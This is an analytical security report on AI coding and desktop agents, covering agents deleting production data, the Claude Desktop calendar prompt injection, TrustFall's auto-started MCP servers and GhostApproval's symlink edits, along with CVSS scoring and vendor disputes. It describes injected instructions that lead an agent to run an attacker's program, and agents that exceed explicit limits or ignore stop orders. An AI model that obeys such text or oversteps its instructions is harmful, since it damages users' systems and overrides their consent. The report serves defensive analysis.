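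There are good reasons to call a failure a vulnerability only when an attacker is involved. An attacker searches for a weakness and uses it repeatedly, while an accident requires an unlucky combination of circumstances. Without that requirement, any harmful mistake by a model could count as a vulnerability, and security teams would have to investigate thousands of misunderstandings. A public warning also works best when it lists an affected version and a fixed one, and there may be neither for a model's tendency to guess.

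The opposing argument is that an accident in which an agent exceeds an explicit instruction already demonstrates a security weakness, and that waiting for an attack would only allow more harm. If an agent can delete a live database during a freeze, only the model's judgement protects the database, so an attacker who plants text where the agent will read it faces no other obstacle. Open WebUI's defect test supports this argument if the missing limit on the agent counts as a defect.

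Some researchers treat this kind of harm as a safety failure. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) defines an unintended behaviour as goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome that departs from the user's intentions, with no adversary involved. It distinguishes this from a lack of capability and lists deleting resources among the harms. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, calls such failures a vulnerability that occurs "under benign usage conditions" in its catalogue entry *Agent API Goal Divergence*. But the entry has only Promptfoo's own number, not a CVE, and no severity rating.

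The argument is strongest when the vendor has presented a limit as enforced. Cursor markets its Plan Mode as allowing the agent only to read until the user approves a plan. According to Crane, a Cursor team member admitted to "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" in December 2025, after an agent deleted files and continued despite explicit orders to stop. The control that failed there would have failed in the same way for a user under attack. Lemkin's freeze is a weaker case because it was only an instruction. He would have a much better claim if Replit's agent now deleted a database in planning-only mode.

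An attacker could also have exploited the lack of separation between Replit's databases. A researcher could probably have made the flaw reportable as a vulnerability by planting an instruction that caused the same deletion. The fix would have been the same, so requiring an attacker affects which team learns of the problem more than what needs fixing.

### Vague and unsupported requests under test

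Neither Lemkin nor Crane can show how often agents go wrong in this way. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a controlled test from 80 software functions in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. Their paper, *INTENTEST*, is the basis for Promptfoo's entry. Each function takes certain values, such as the time a guest may enter a house. The researchers divided the possible requests into those with valid values, those with values the function does not support, and those missing essential information. They then divided each group into cells, one for each kind of value.

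For every cell, a language model wrote an everyday request and reworded it without changing its meaning. A smaller model picked the rewordings most likely to confuse an agent, and the agent received up to five of them. A cell counted as a failure if at least one attempt produced an error. The agent was supposed to refuse or warn if a request was unsupported, and ask for clarification if it was vague.

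In one example, a user asked an agent to give a guest weekly access through a smart lock that could grant access only permanently or for a fixed period. The agent granted permanent access. Across three models and five fields, agents failed in 51.2% to 82.0% of cells for vague requests and 45.5% to 85.4% for unsupported ones.

The method searches for troublesome wording and counts a single error in five attempts as a failure, so these are not everyday failure rates. Many of the errors would do little harm. Valid requests failed about as often, in 51.2% to 82.9% of cells, so vagueness alone does not explain the results. The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B, are old and fairly small.

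*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested situations closer to what happened at PocketOS. The researchers gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as removing old branches or restarting a service, and worded each in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. Some wordings named the exact object to change, while others used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several objects. The researchers switched off approval prompts and compared the system before and after each run.

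The five combinations of agent and model changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. When they acted on prompts that named the target exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest references, this fell to 8.6%. The agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

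The prompts were deliberately ambiguous and none of the models was a flagship from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the figures aren't estimates of how often a current agent will destroy a company's data. But it is worrying that the models' behavior didn't depend on the consequences, since people usually become more careful when a mistake would be permanent.

Besides deleting data, agents can expose sensitive information in response to harmless requests, as Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint evaluation by South Korea's and Singapore's AI safety institutes. *BARC-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark of harmless requests, found that all four models it tested judged the limits of file operations more consistently than those of communication.

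### Three faults and their repairs

A loss like Crane's can combine three faults: the model misread the request, the tool had no limit, and the user granted too much access. Zhong and colleagues sorted their 290 reports into similar categories. The model contributed to 168, the software around it to 218, and the user's review of its actions to 105, with many reports in more than one category. The user category covers careless or uninformed approval more than excessive access. Some of the reports involve attackers.

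A vendor can make misreading rarer by training the model, but cannot eliminate it with a patch. The company that sells the agent may also not be the one that makes the model. Explicit limits in the prompt help. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, the share of Claude Code runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. But Lemkin had also stated his limits, so stating them does not guarantee that an agent will follow them.

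A missing limit on what an agent can do is the fault that a vendor can most clearly patch. Replit started separating its databases over a weekend, and Railway made deletions reversible within about a week. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests of agents on harmless tasks. Agents took out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three more permissive tools. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the tool. Part of the difference may arise because an agent that stops to ask does less of everything, including useful work.

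People also stop reading approval questions when an agent asks them constantly. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, automatic approval of the agent's actions contributed to the problem. Their remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the file system matched the usual 99% success rate and interrupted the user less often. It would not have undone the PocketOS deletion, which happened on Railway's servers, and no file system can take back a secret that an agent has already sent to someone.

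Users are partly responsible for fixing excessive access. No vendor can stop a customer from leaving a powerful key in a file, and Crane's company could have stored its token elsewhere. But Crane could not have chosen a token that only allowed domain changes, because Railway did not offer one. Abdelwahab promised to make clearer what each token can do. That would help customers choose among the existing tokens, but Railway would have to change the permissions themselves to offer a domain token that cannot delete a database.

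## Claude Desktop Extensions: a vague request and a hostile calendar entry

On 9 February 2026, the browser security firm LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Unlike the PocketOS deletion, the attack it describes involves an outsider, as well as a user who leaves a lot to the agent's judgement. She asks Claude to check her latest calendar events and "then take care of it for me". Someone else wrote one of the events, and it contains instructions to download a program and run it. Claude follows them on her computer. This is remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

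Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for personal computers, and its extensions give Claude access to files, applications and other tools on the computer. Each extension contains a server that provides these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. LayerX says that browser extensions run in a sandbox, while these run with "full system privileges". Anthropic's current documentation says that an extension can access only what the user can. That is more accurate, but it still includes the user's files and saved passwords, which are what most attackers want.

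### What had to be in place

Claude Desktop cannot run code when first installed, according to *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, an analysis by Geordie AI, another security vendor. The user must turn on the Google Calendar connector, which is off by default, sign in to Google, and install a tool that can run commands. LayerX used Desktop Commander.

Anthropic adds a third condition, that the user had allowed these tools to run without prompts. LayerX reports that no confirmation prompt appeared, but doesn't say how it had configured the test machine. If Claude skipped a prompt that should have appeared, a control failed and Anthropic has little defence. If the tester had switched the prompts off, Claude did what the setting allows. Anthropic's version is more specific, and its documentation describes approval requests with an "Always allow" option, so the rest of this section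 assumes that Anthropic is right.

The figures of more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions come from LayerX, which doesn't explain how it counted them. They are also a poor measure of exposure, because the attack needs a source that strangers can write to and a tool that runs commands, and LayerX doesn't estimate how many people have both. LayerX calls the attack reliable but doesn't give a success rate or name the model it tested.

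### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told Infosecurity Magazine that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). It described the MCP integration as a local development tool that runs in the user's own environment. Users choose which servers to run and grant them permissions, and the servers can access whatever those permissions allow. A victim would have had to install the tools intentionally and let them run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution with MCP servers as with other third-party software.

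In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez went further, saying the security boundary "is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the existing security controls on the user's system. She also said that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that Anthropic, like the rest of the industry, is working on it.

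This reply is strongest on the executor, Desktop Commander, which exists to run commands. Someone who installs it and turns off the prompts should expect it to run them.

The phrase "local development tool" is harder to accept. Anthropic's *Desktop Extensions*, the post that launched the feature, said the company was making MCP servers "accessible to everyone—not just developers". It described a curated directory where users could install extensions with one click and without "vetting code", and said Anthropic's team reviewed submissions for quality and security. The company's current help page still refers to "Anthropic-reviewed tools". A user could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had done some of the checking that it now recommends to her. A separate advisory, Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions Tool Chaining Vulnerability*, warns that distribution through a marketplace may create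 false assumptions of this kind. Reviewing each extension by itself also would not catch LayerX's attack, because the calendar connector and the executor both work as described.

### Two permissions and the path between them

Anthropic treats permission for each tool as covering whatever Claude does with the tools together. One argument for this is that an agent would be of little use if it could never pass results from one tool to another. A tool that executes commands, for example, often gets them from text that Claude has read in a file or a web page.

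But a user who connects her calendar and installs the executor has only let Claude see her appointments and run programs for her. She has not decided whether someone who sends her an invitation may choose the program. Before she connected the calendar, letting Claude run commands without prompts exposed her mainly to Claude's mistakes. Afterwards, it also exposed her to anyone who could add an entry to that calendar, and neither LayerX nor Anthropic describes the product telling her this. Hardy's compiler likewise did harm only by combining authority from two sources.

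LayerX asks for explicit, informed consent, at least once, before calendar data reaches a tool that can run code. It says there is no legitimate reason to skip this step. That claim is too strong, because a developer might keep her own reminders to run a backup in her calendar, but answering one consent request would be little trouble for her.

Geordie AI doubts that Anthropic could fix the problem without doing damage. In its view, ending the automatic chaining of tools would remove the main reason to use the product, separating the tools' privileges would break legitimate workflows, and nobody knows how to defend the model reliably against prompt injection. But it also recommends always requiring an explicit human decision before code runs, however confident the agent is, and this fourth remedy needs no breakthrough.

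Claude Desktop could, for example, ask again before running a program if Claude has read text from outside during the session, even when the user has chosen "Always allow". This would apply Willison and Bista's rule of thumb about dropping a model's privileges. Users would see more prompts, and would soon ignore them if the agent reads web pages all day. If it only occasionally checks a calendar, the prompts would be rare enough for users to notice.

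The missing confirmation prompt also counts against the user. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison describes a chain in which prompt injection leads to a confused deputy and then to automatic tool use. He stresses the automatic step because many products rely on human confirmation to stop such attacks. A user who turns confirmation off removes that protection herself. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she knew that strangers' text could reach the executor.

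### What "take care of it" covers

LayerX argues that a human assistant would take the request to mean sorting out scheduling conflicts. That is the natural reading for a calendar full of meetings, but LayerX wrote its entry as a task with steps, and an assistant who found such a task in her employer's calendar might well carry it out. So Claude's interpretation wasn't absurd, and the user had given it some authority to act on the entries.

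The user had not given that authority to the people who wrote the calendar entries. A human assistant told to deal with the post will pay the electricity bill, but won't send money to everyone who writes in asking for it. He considers who is asking and how unusual the request is, and checks when in doubt. He should clearly check before downloading and running a stranger's program. In this report's terms, the harm is a steered action. It is also an authorised action to the extent that the tool permissions cover it, but the user never requested it.

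The vague wording probably helped the attacker. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, a plain hidden order almost never worked when the user had asked for a summary. LayerX says it used no hidden text or special phrasing. Its attack probably worked because the user had asked Claude to act on what it read, which made the instructions look like part of the task. LayerX would have had a stronger case if the user had asked only for a list of conflicts, because that request can't be read as asking Claude to run a program.

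### Who should supply safe settings

The analysts who spoke to CSO Online accepted LayerX's facts but disagreed about who was responsible for the problem. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI vendor Oakie.ai, said that chaining actions is the purpose of an autonomous agent and can't be fixed. He recommended "proper deployment controls", as with any business software that has privileged access, though he also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber countered this kind of defence by pointing out that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code and then shipped Desktop Extensions without it.

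Frank Dickson of the market research firm IDC also rejected the view that the problem is unavoidable with agents. He blamed a young software company moving into an area it didn't understand, but said that customers should expect such mistakes and protect themselves. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, doubted that they could. He said an IT department can put limits around a desktop application but can't supply permission controls that the application lacks. He also blamed the industry, which has no common standard for what an agent may do.

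Fisher's point is the most useful for dividing the work. Customers can decide which extensions to allow, and business customers could already do this before the disclosure, as Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist* (2025) shows. An administrator could have used the list to keep an executor out, but could not have used it to allow both tools while blocking commands from the calendar. Only Anthropic could build that control, and a person using Claude Desktop at home has no administrator.

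LayerX researcher Roy Paz said that Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. If that is true, it supports Lambros's argument, but Paz gave no details of his tests. His colleague Eyal Arazi noted that most rival products run inside a browser, with no direct access to the system. They are safer partly because they can do less, so Claude Code is a fairer comparison for Claude Desktop Extensions.

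### "Zero-click" and ten out of ten

LayerX calls the attack "zero-click", a term for attacks that succeed without any action by the victim, but in its own account the attacker has to wait for the user to type a request. The request is an ordinary one and she doesn't have to open the hostile entry, so she would have little reason to be suspicious.

The need for a user's request affects the severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10 and belongs to FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the 10.0 himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the values behind it, but LayerX's disclosure doesn't include them. In version 3, a flaw can reach 10.0 only if it needs no user interaction and the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's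 security scope. FIRST counts interaction as required when a user must "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited", and the request to Claude is such an action.

The score can be recomputed with version 3.1, whose base equation is identical to that of 3.0, as Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, note. Assume an attack over a network that is easy to carry out, needs no prior access and causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The equation first measures how easy the flaw is to exploit, where the final 0.62 stands for required interaction (it would otherwise be 0.85):

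8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

The three total losses, at 0.56 each, combine to 1 − 0.44³ = 0.9148. With a change of scope, the impact is:

7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048

The base score is 1.08 × (2.835 + 6.048) = 9.594, which FIRST's rules round up to 9.6. Other readings of the attack give lower scores:

| Attack route | User interaction | Scope | Score | Rating |
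|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | None | Changed | 10.0 | Critical |
| Network | Required | Changed | 9.6 | Critical |
| Network | Required | Unchanged | 8.8 | High |
| Local | Required | Unchanged | 7.8 | High |

The change of scope is debatable. Under FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), scope is unchanged when a hostile document compromises other files through a simple PDF reader, because the reader has no access controls separate from the operating system's. LayerX's complaint that nothing isolates the extensions from the computer therefore weakens its case for the top score. But Claude Desktop has its own tool permissions, which supports a change of scope. The local route fits less well. FIRST uses it when one program receives the hostile data and passes it to a second program that contains the flaw, but here the weakness is in how Claude itself handles the entry.

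Geordie AI proposes a score of 7.6 to 8.0, partly because the user has to configure so much first. But FIRST tells scorers to assume any reasonable configuration the attack needs, and gives disabling security features as an example of an unreasonable one. Whether "Always allow" counts as disabling a security feature raises the same argument about consent. The setting is hard to call unreasonable in itself, because Anthropic offers it and, for connectors that users add by web address, advises choosing it only for trusted servers.

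Anthropic's answer didn't depend on the damage being small, so none of this arithmetic would have changed it, as an earlier case shows. In July 2025 Koi Security reported that three of Anthropic's own extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, let a malicious web page run commands on the user's computer. According to Koi Security's *PromptJacking*, Anthropic rated the flaws 8.9 and released full fixes by 28 August. Those attacks also relied on prompt injection, and the user also had to install an extension and ask Claude a question. But the extensions contained a coding error, because they inserted text into commands without making it safe. A user who installs a connector for opening web pages hasn't agreed to let it run arbitrary commands.

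Anthropic thus accepted a finding rated 8.9 and refused one rated 10.0, in line with Open WebUI's test of where the defect is. The distinction is fair for deciding whether an extension's code needs a patch, but it leaves out the design of the application that connects the extensions. LayerX's finding has no CVE, according to BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerability Exposes Users to Zero-Click RCE*, so scanners can't warn a company whose staff have the risky combination of extensions.

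### Changes since February

Anthropic has since changed some of the controls around these tools, without presenting the changes as a response to LayerX. In early May 2026, it made "Always allow" permissions survive a restart of the desktop application and display their scope (Anthropic, 2026). Users can now see more clearly what they have allowed, but a careless choice also lasts longer. Later that month, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), administrators on its Enterprise plan became able to choose which connectors and individual tools each role in the organisation may use. A company can therefore give calendar access and code execution to different roles. An employee whose role includes both still depends on the approval prompt, and desktop extensions still run with the employee's own permissions.

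## TrustFall: whether trusting a folder is consent to run its programs

On 7 May 2026 the AI security company Adversa AI published Utevsky's *TrustFall*, which demonstrated an attack on coding tools. A downloaded project can include its own MCP servers and a settings file that approves them in advance. Once the developer accepts the trust prompt, the tool starts those programs on her computer with all her privileges. They can read her keys and her other projects before she has typed a request. The model plays no part in this attack, whereas LayerX's worked because Claude obeyed a stranger's text.

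Better resistance to prompt injection would therefore not help. The feature has a legitimate purpose. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) explains that it lets colleagues who download a project get the same tools without setting them up by hand. Donenfeld and Vanunu, who work for Check Point, another security firm, found several earlier flaws in the same part of Claude Code.

### Four prompts compared

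Utevsky began with Claude Code, and Adversa then tried the command-line versions of three rival tools. In all four, accepting the trust prompt started the project's programs.

| Tool | Warning about MCP servers | List of the servers | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI (Cursor) | Yes | No | Trust |
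| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No | Yes |

Every tool preselects the accepting answer, so the user can accept by pressing Enter once. Utevsky concludes that the exposure is the same in every tool and only the wording differs. But whether the user consented depends mostly on the wording. A developer who accepts Gemini CLI's list knows that particular programs are about to start, while a Copilot CLI user doesn't. The list can still mislead, because the attacker picks the names and can call a hostile program "linter", after a common kind of tool for checking code.

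Adversa compared the other tools only after Anthropic had replied. It then decided that the problem was an industry convention, and that one can disclose a vulnerability to a vendor "but not a convention". As a result, Anthropic is the only vendor whose answer Adversa reports. Adversa's reasoning is odd, because each company writes its own prompt and could improve it.

### Before the prompt and after it

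Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Utevsky, the company regards the trust prompt as the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration. It considers the boundary broken if a project's program runs before the user accepts, but treats a program that runs afterwards as intended behaviour that the user has authorised. Anthropic did not answer Help Net Security's request for comment for *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) does, however, quote Anthropic's August reply to another report, in which the company defended the same boundary.

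The rule matches Anthropic's handling of the three CVEs that Utevsky cites. In each case, a hostile project could trigger actions before the user had agreed to anything. The details below come from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and from two entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* and *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026). The scores use CVSS 4.0.

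| CVE | Published | What a hostile project could do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | October 2025 | Run code before the user accepted the trust prompt | 8.7 (high) |
| CVE-2026-21852 | January 2026 | Collect the user's Anthropic access key before the prompt appeared | 5.3 (medium) |
| CVE-2026-33068 | March 2026 | Stop the prompt from appearing and put Claude Code in a permissive mode | 7.7 (high) |

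Utevsky instead reads this history as three patches for one root cause: a project's own settings can grant it powers, and Anthropic has fixed those settings one at a time without reviewing them all. That is a fair engineering criticism, but the details fit Anthropic's rule better. Utevsky writes that Anthropic fixed the second flaw by barring projects from changing the setting, but Donenfeld and Vanunu, who reported the flaw, write that Anthropic made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before sending any requests.

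Two flaws outside Utevsky's list also fit the rule. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), a project could run code before the prompt through Yarn, a tool for installing software packages. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), a project could be disguised as a folder the user had already trusted.

The rule is easy to apply because a triage team can check whether a program ran before or after the click without judging what the user understood. But that understanding matters if the click is supposed to count as consent.

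### The warning that Anthropic removed

Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary where it likes, but objects that developers don't know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code warned that a project's MCP file could run code. It offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder but leave MCP servers off, or refuse. Anthropic replaced that warning with a "quick safety check" whose main question is "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The prompt adds only that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

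In Anthropic's favour, the trust prompt does include the word "execute", and a developer should know that running a stranger's files is risky. But "here" is misleading, because the project's programs can reach everything she can, far outside the folder. She also can't tell from a sentence about what Claude Code may do that the project's own programs will start at once, whatever Claude does.

Anthropic has treated a gap like this as a vulnerability before. In July 2025 Check Point reported that a project could run commands through hooks, which Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. The prompt at the time mentioned executing files "with your permission", so Check Point's Donenfeld and Vanunu expected a second prompt before anything ran. Instead, their test program opened as soon as they accepted the first. Because it ran after they accepted, it would not have counted as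 a flaw under the rule Anthropic later gave Adversa. But Anthropic published an advisory with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces. Anthropic's stated reason was that the warning "did not properly document" what accepting would allow, and it fixed the problem by making the warning clearer.

The advisory and Utevsky's complaint both concern missing information, though Anthropic could argue that the cases differ because the 2025 wording implied a second question that never came, while the current wording is merely brief. Donenfeld and Vanunu also report that the clearer warning mentioned MCP commands, so version 2.1 seems to have removed wording that Anthropic had added as a security fix. This is better evidence for Adversa's side than the three CVEs, though Utevsky's list of related flaws omits it.

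How many people the wording protects is less certain. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the clearer warning would make users much harder to trick, so they looked for a way around the prompt. SecurityWeek likens the current prompt to Chrome's security warnings, which almost everyone accepts. Utevsky reports no test of how many developers refused under the old wording. Still, because Anthropic treats the click as consent, it has more reason to explain the click than a vendor that uses such a prompt only as a reminder.

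### Two settings with different warnings

Utevsky also compares two settings a project can include. The first lets Claude use its built-in tools without asking. Before applying it, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. The other approves the project's MCP servers and triggers no second warning. Utevsky considers the MCP setting more dangerous because the servers start immediately, whereas an attacker who uses the first setting must still get Claude to do something harmful.

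Anthropic answered, in Utevsky's paraphrase, that the two settings operate on different surfaces. On this view, the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one surface, and its absence from the other doesn't mean a boundary is missing. That is reasonable up to a point, because vendors would add fewer optional safeguards if each one created a duty to add it elsewhere.

It doesn't settle the question of consent, however. Anthropic evidently thought that accepting the trust prompt was not enough to let a project switch off Claude's approval prompts. It's hard to see why the same click should be enough to let a program run without any approval prompt.

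### Workspace trust in ordinary editors

Anthropic told Immersive Labs, a cybersecurity training company, that Claude Code follows "the same model" as Workspace Trust in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Editors have reason to ask about trust even without an agent, because a project's settings can start helper programs. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* extends the idea to agents. A project's MCP configuration inherits Workspace Trust, and Microsoft advises developers to review it, including any changes by other people, before trusting the project.

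Microsoft relied on the same idea in October 2025, when it rejected a report Tenable had submitted that year about prompt injection through file names in Copilot Chat. In Tenable's test, the assistant ran a program from the project and sent data to an outside server. Typing "hello" was enough to start the attack, though it didn't work every time and some steps needed the user's approval. Later in October, Microsoft said it was passing Tenable's material to its engineers.

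Microsoft has a point, because whoever wrote a trusted project can already make it run code in simpler ways and gains little by putting instructions in a file name. But Microsoft's defence relies on a broader idea of trust than Anthropic's does. Someone who trusts an MCP configuration has at least trusted something meant to start programs, whereas a developer who trusts a folder has no reason to expect her assistant to follow instructions in a file name.

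### Whether a compulsory click is consent

Immersive Labs points out that a developer who doesn't accept Claude Code's prompt cannot use the tool. That alone doesn't make her consent meaningless. People often accept terms of sale knowing they must otherwise go without the product, and she can read a suspicious project in another program.

One click lets Claude work on the files and also lets the project start programs. But someone who wants Claude to check an unfamiliar project for anything suspicious has good reason to allow the first and refuse the second. Claude Code's old prompt let users do that. The code editor Zed also separates the two permissions. It opens every project in a restricted mode and doesn't start the project's MCP servers until the user trusts the project.

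A well-informed user can limit her consent in other ways. Anthropic documents options for blocking particular servers or ignoring a project's settings altogether. Utevsky recommends a centrally managed settings file, which no project can override. But Adversa's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security that he hasn't often seen companies configure it securely. Developers also have little reason to look for these options if the prompt doesn't mention MCP servers.

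Consent can also outlast the facts it was based on. In the case Immersive Labs reported, the maintainer of an open-source project trusts her own folder. Months later, she switches to a stranger's proposed change to review it. As soon as she opens Claude Code, it starts an MCP server that the change added. She had answered the trust prompt truthfully, since she did create the project. Anthropic replied that trust covers content "subsequently checked out into it, including other branches", and that a malicious change to a trusted project is outside the prompt's threat model.

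Immersive Labs concedes that VS Code works the same way, but argues that an agent is different because just opening it can run the new content. It proposes that Claude Code keep a fingerprint of the configuration files and ask again when one changes. Immersive Labs admits that some users would click through that prompt too. But users would rarely see it in a project whose configuration seldom changes, and it could show which file had changed, so it would be more informative than the original prompt.

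### Build systems with nobody to ask

Some teams run Claude Code on automated build systems, which check each proposed change to a project. No one is at the terminal to answer the trust prompt, so Claude Code skips it. Utevsky showed with a test project that a program in a proposed change could send out the build machine's stored secrets, including one planted for the test. Anthropic's official GitHub integration approves a project's MCP servers automatically, so the attacker doesn't need the settings file.

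Anthropic's rule depends on whether something happens before or after the prompt, so it gives no answer here, where no prompt appears. The company could argue that whoever set up the build system consented by configuring it. Anthropic's current documentation discloses that unattended sessions load a project's servers without asking. Build systems also routinely run contributors' code to test it, so a sensible operator already keeps valuable keys out of those systems.

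But the operator agreed at most to let Claude Code examine strangers' changes, and the attacker chose the program that runs. If programs may run after the prompt because somebody consented, they should stay off when nobody could consent, unless the operator has turned them on. Anthropic already has a similar check for one case. According to the June 2026 version of its security page, an option that uses a separate working copy of the project requires someone to have trusted the folder beforehand, even in an unattended run.

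Until the default changes, Utevsky advises teams to run Claude Code unattended only on changes a person has already reviewed. The advice is sound, but it rules out using the agent for the first review of a stranger's work.

### Changes since May

Anthropic has since changed the trust prompt and the settings around it, but has not presented the changes as a response to TrustFall. In July 2026 the prompt began to name the top folder of the project that the permission covers, according to *Claude Code v2.1.218 Major Updates* (2026), a summary by the Japanese technology company Classmethod. The prompt still does not show which programs will start if a developer grants that permission.

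By November, Anthropic's security page described a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers. As described, this is the second prompt Utevsky had asked for. It may not be new, since the June version of the page already listed new MCP servers among the things that require the user's trust. TrustFall worked by answering such prompts in advance, and Anthropic's documentation still refers to approvals "committed to the repository", so a project can apparently still supply some of the approvals itself. In August, Immersive Labs reported that no second prompt appeared in a folder the user had already trusted.

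A project can also approve individual tools in advance. According to Anthropic's July documentation, approvals in the project's shared settings file take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Anthropic exempts approvals in the local settings file because it considers that file the user's own. Utevsky had warned in May that an attacker can put a local settings file in the project too, so the exemption is safe only if Claude Code checks where the file came from.

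In its changelog for early November, Anthropic (2026) lists another feature that now requires trust. Claude Code registers plugin sources from an added folder only after the user has accepted that folder's own prompt. This follows Anthropic's rule and closes another route by which a project's contents could take effect before the user trusts it. It also means that the user permits more with each click, so the missing explanation matters more.

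## GhostApproval: approving an edit that the prompt misdescribes

Utevsky complained that Claude Code's trust prompt left too much out. On 8 July 2026, *GhostApproval*, by the cloud security company Wiz, showed that an approval prompt can also name the wrong file. Wiz tested six coding tools on a project containing a symbolic link, which looks like an ordinary file but leads to a different one. The link had a harmless name but led to a sensitive file outside the project, so an agent that followed the project's instructions to edit the link changed the sensitive file. An attacker could use this to gain lasting access to the developer's computer.

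The harm was a steered action in every tool, but the user's role varied. Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Claude Code asked the user to approve the edit but showed only the link's harmless name. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file, then let the user undo the edit. Augment changed the file without asking.

### Six answers to one report

All dates in the table are in 2026.

| Vendor and tool | User's part in the edit | Reported | Response | CVE | Fix |
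|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Q Developer) | Could undo it afterwards | 5 March | Accepted | CVE-2026-12958 | 27 May |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Approved it under the link's name | 14 February | Refused on 15 February | None | Date disputed |
| Augment | None | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged on 24 February, later refused | None | None |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | Could reject it afterwards | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June | None | None by 8 July |
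| Cursor | Approved it under the link's name | 27 February | Accepted | CVE-2026-50549 | 5 June |
| Google (Antigravity) | Approved it under the link's name | 26 February | Accepted | Undecided on 8 July | 22 May |

After Wiz published, Augment told the trade publication SC Media that it had reproduced the findings but considered the behaviour expected and would not issue a patch, according to *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, an essay by the security consultant clinesec. Augment's refusal is harder to defend than Anthropic's, because Augment can't point to an approval by the user, who had only installed the tool and asked it to work on a project.

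Wiz writes that "the majority of vendors" chose to fix the flaw, but only three of the six did. It also says they did so promptly, although the fixes took about 12 to 14 weeks.

Google owns Wiz, which SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions but Wiz's disclosure does not. Wiz rated the flaw in Google's Antigravity as critical, so it didn't play down its parent company's mistake. But it praises Google for engaging constructively, and it presents a prompt from Anthropic, a competitor of Google's, as the clearest example of a misleading one. Readers can check Amazon's response in its security bulletin and Cursor's in the CVE it issued, but they depend largely on Wiz for Google's. Wiz also sells a product that detects this attack.

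### Why Wiz counts two weaknesses

Wiz classifies the problem under two entries in a standard list of software weaknesses. The first covers programs that follow a link without checking where it leads, a mistake that has caused security flaws since the early days of Unix. The second covers interfaces that misrepresent critical information to the user.

The distinction is useful because following a link is often legitimate. A developer may keep one settings file, link to it from several projects, and want her agent's edits to reach it. The approval prompt exists so that she can tell such edits from hostile ones. If it shows the link's name but hides the destination, she can't do that, and the prompt gives her false reassurance about a weakness she might otherwise have caught.

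The two weaknesses also need different fixes. A tool that writes before asking has to be changed so that it waits for the user's answer, and Wiz says a confirmation should be "a gate, not an undo button". A tool that already asks first has to work out the real destination, display it, and warn the user if it lies outside the project. Augment had only the first weakness, since it showed no prompt that could mislead anyone.

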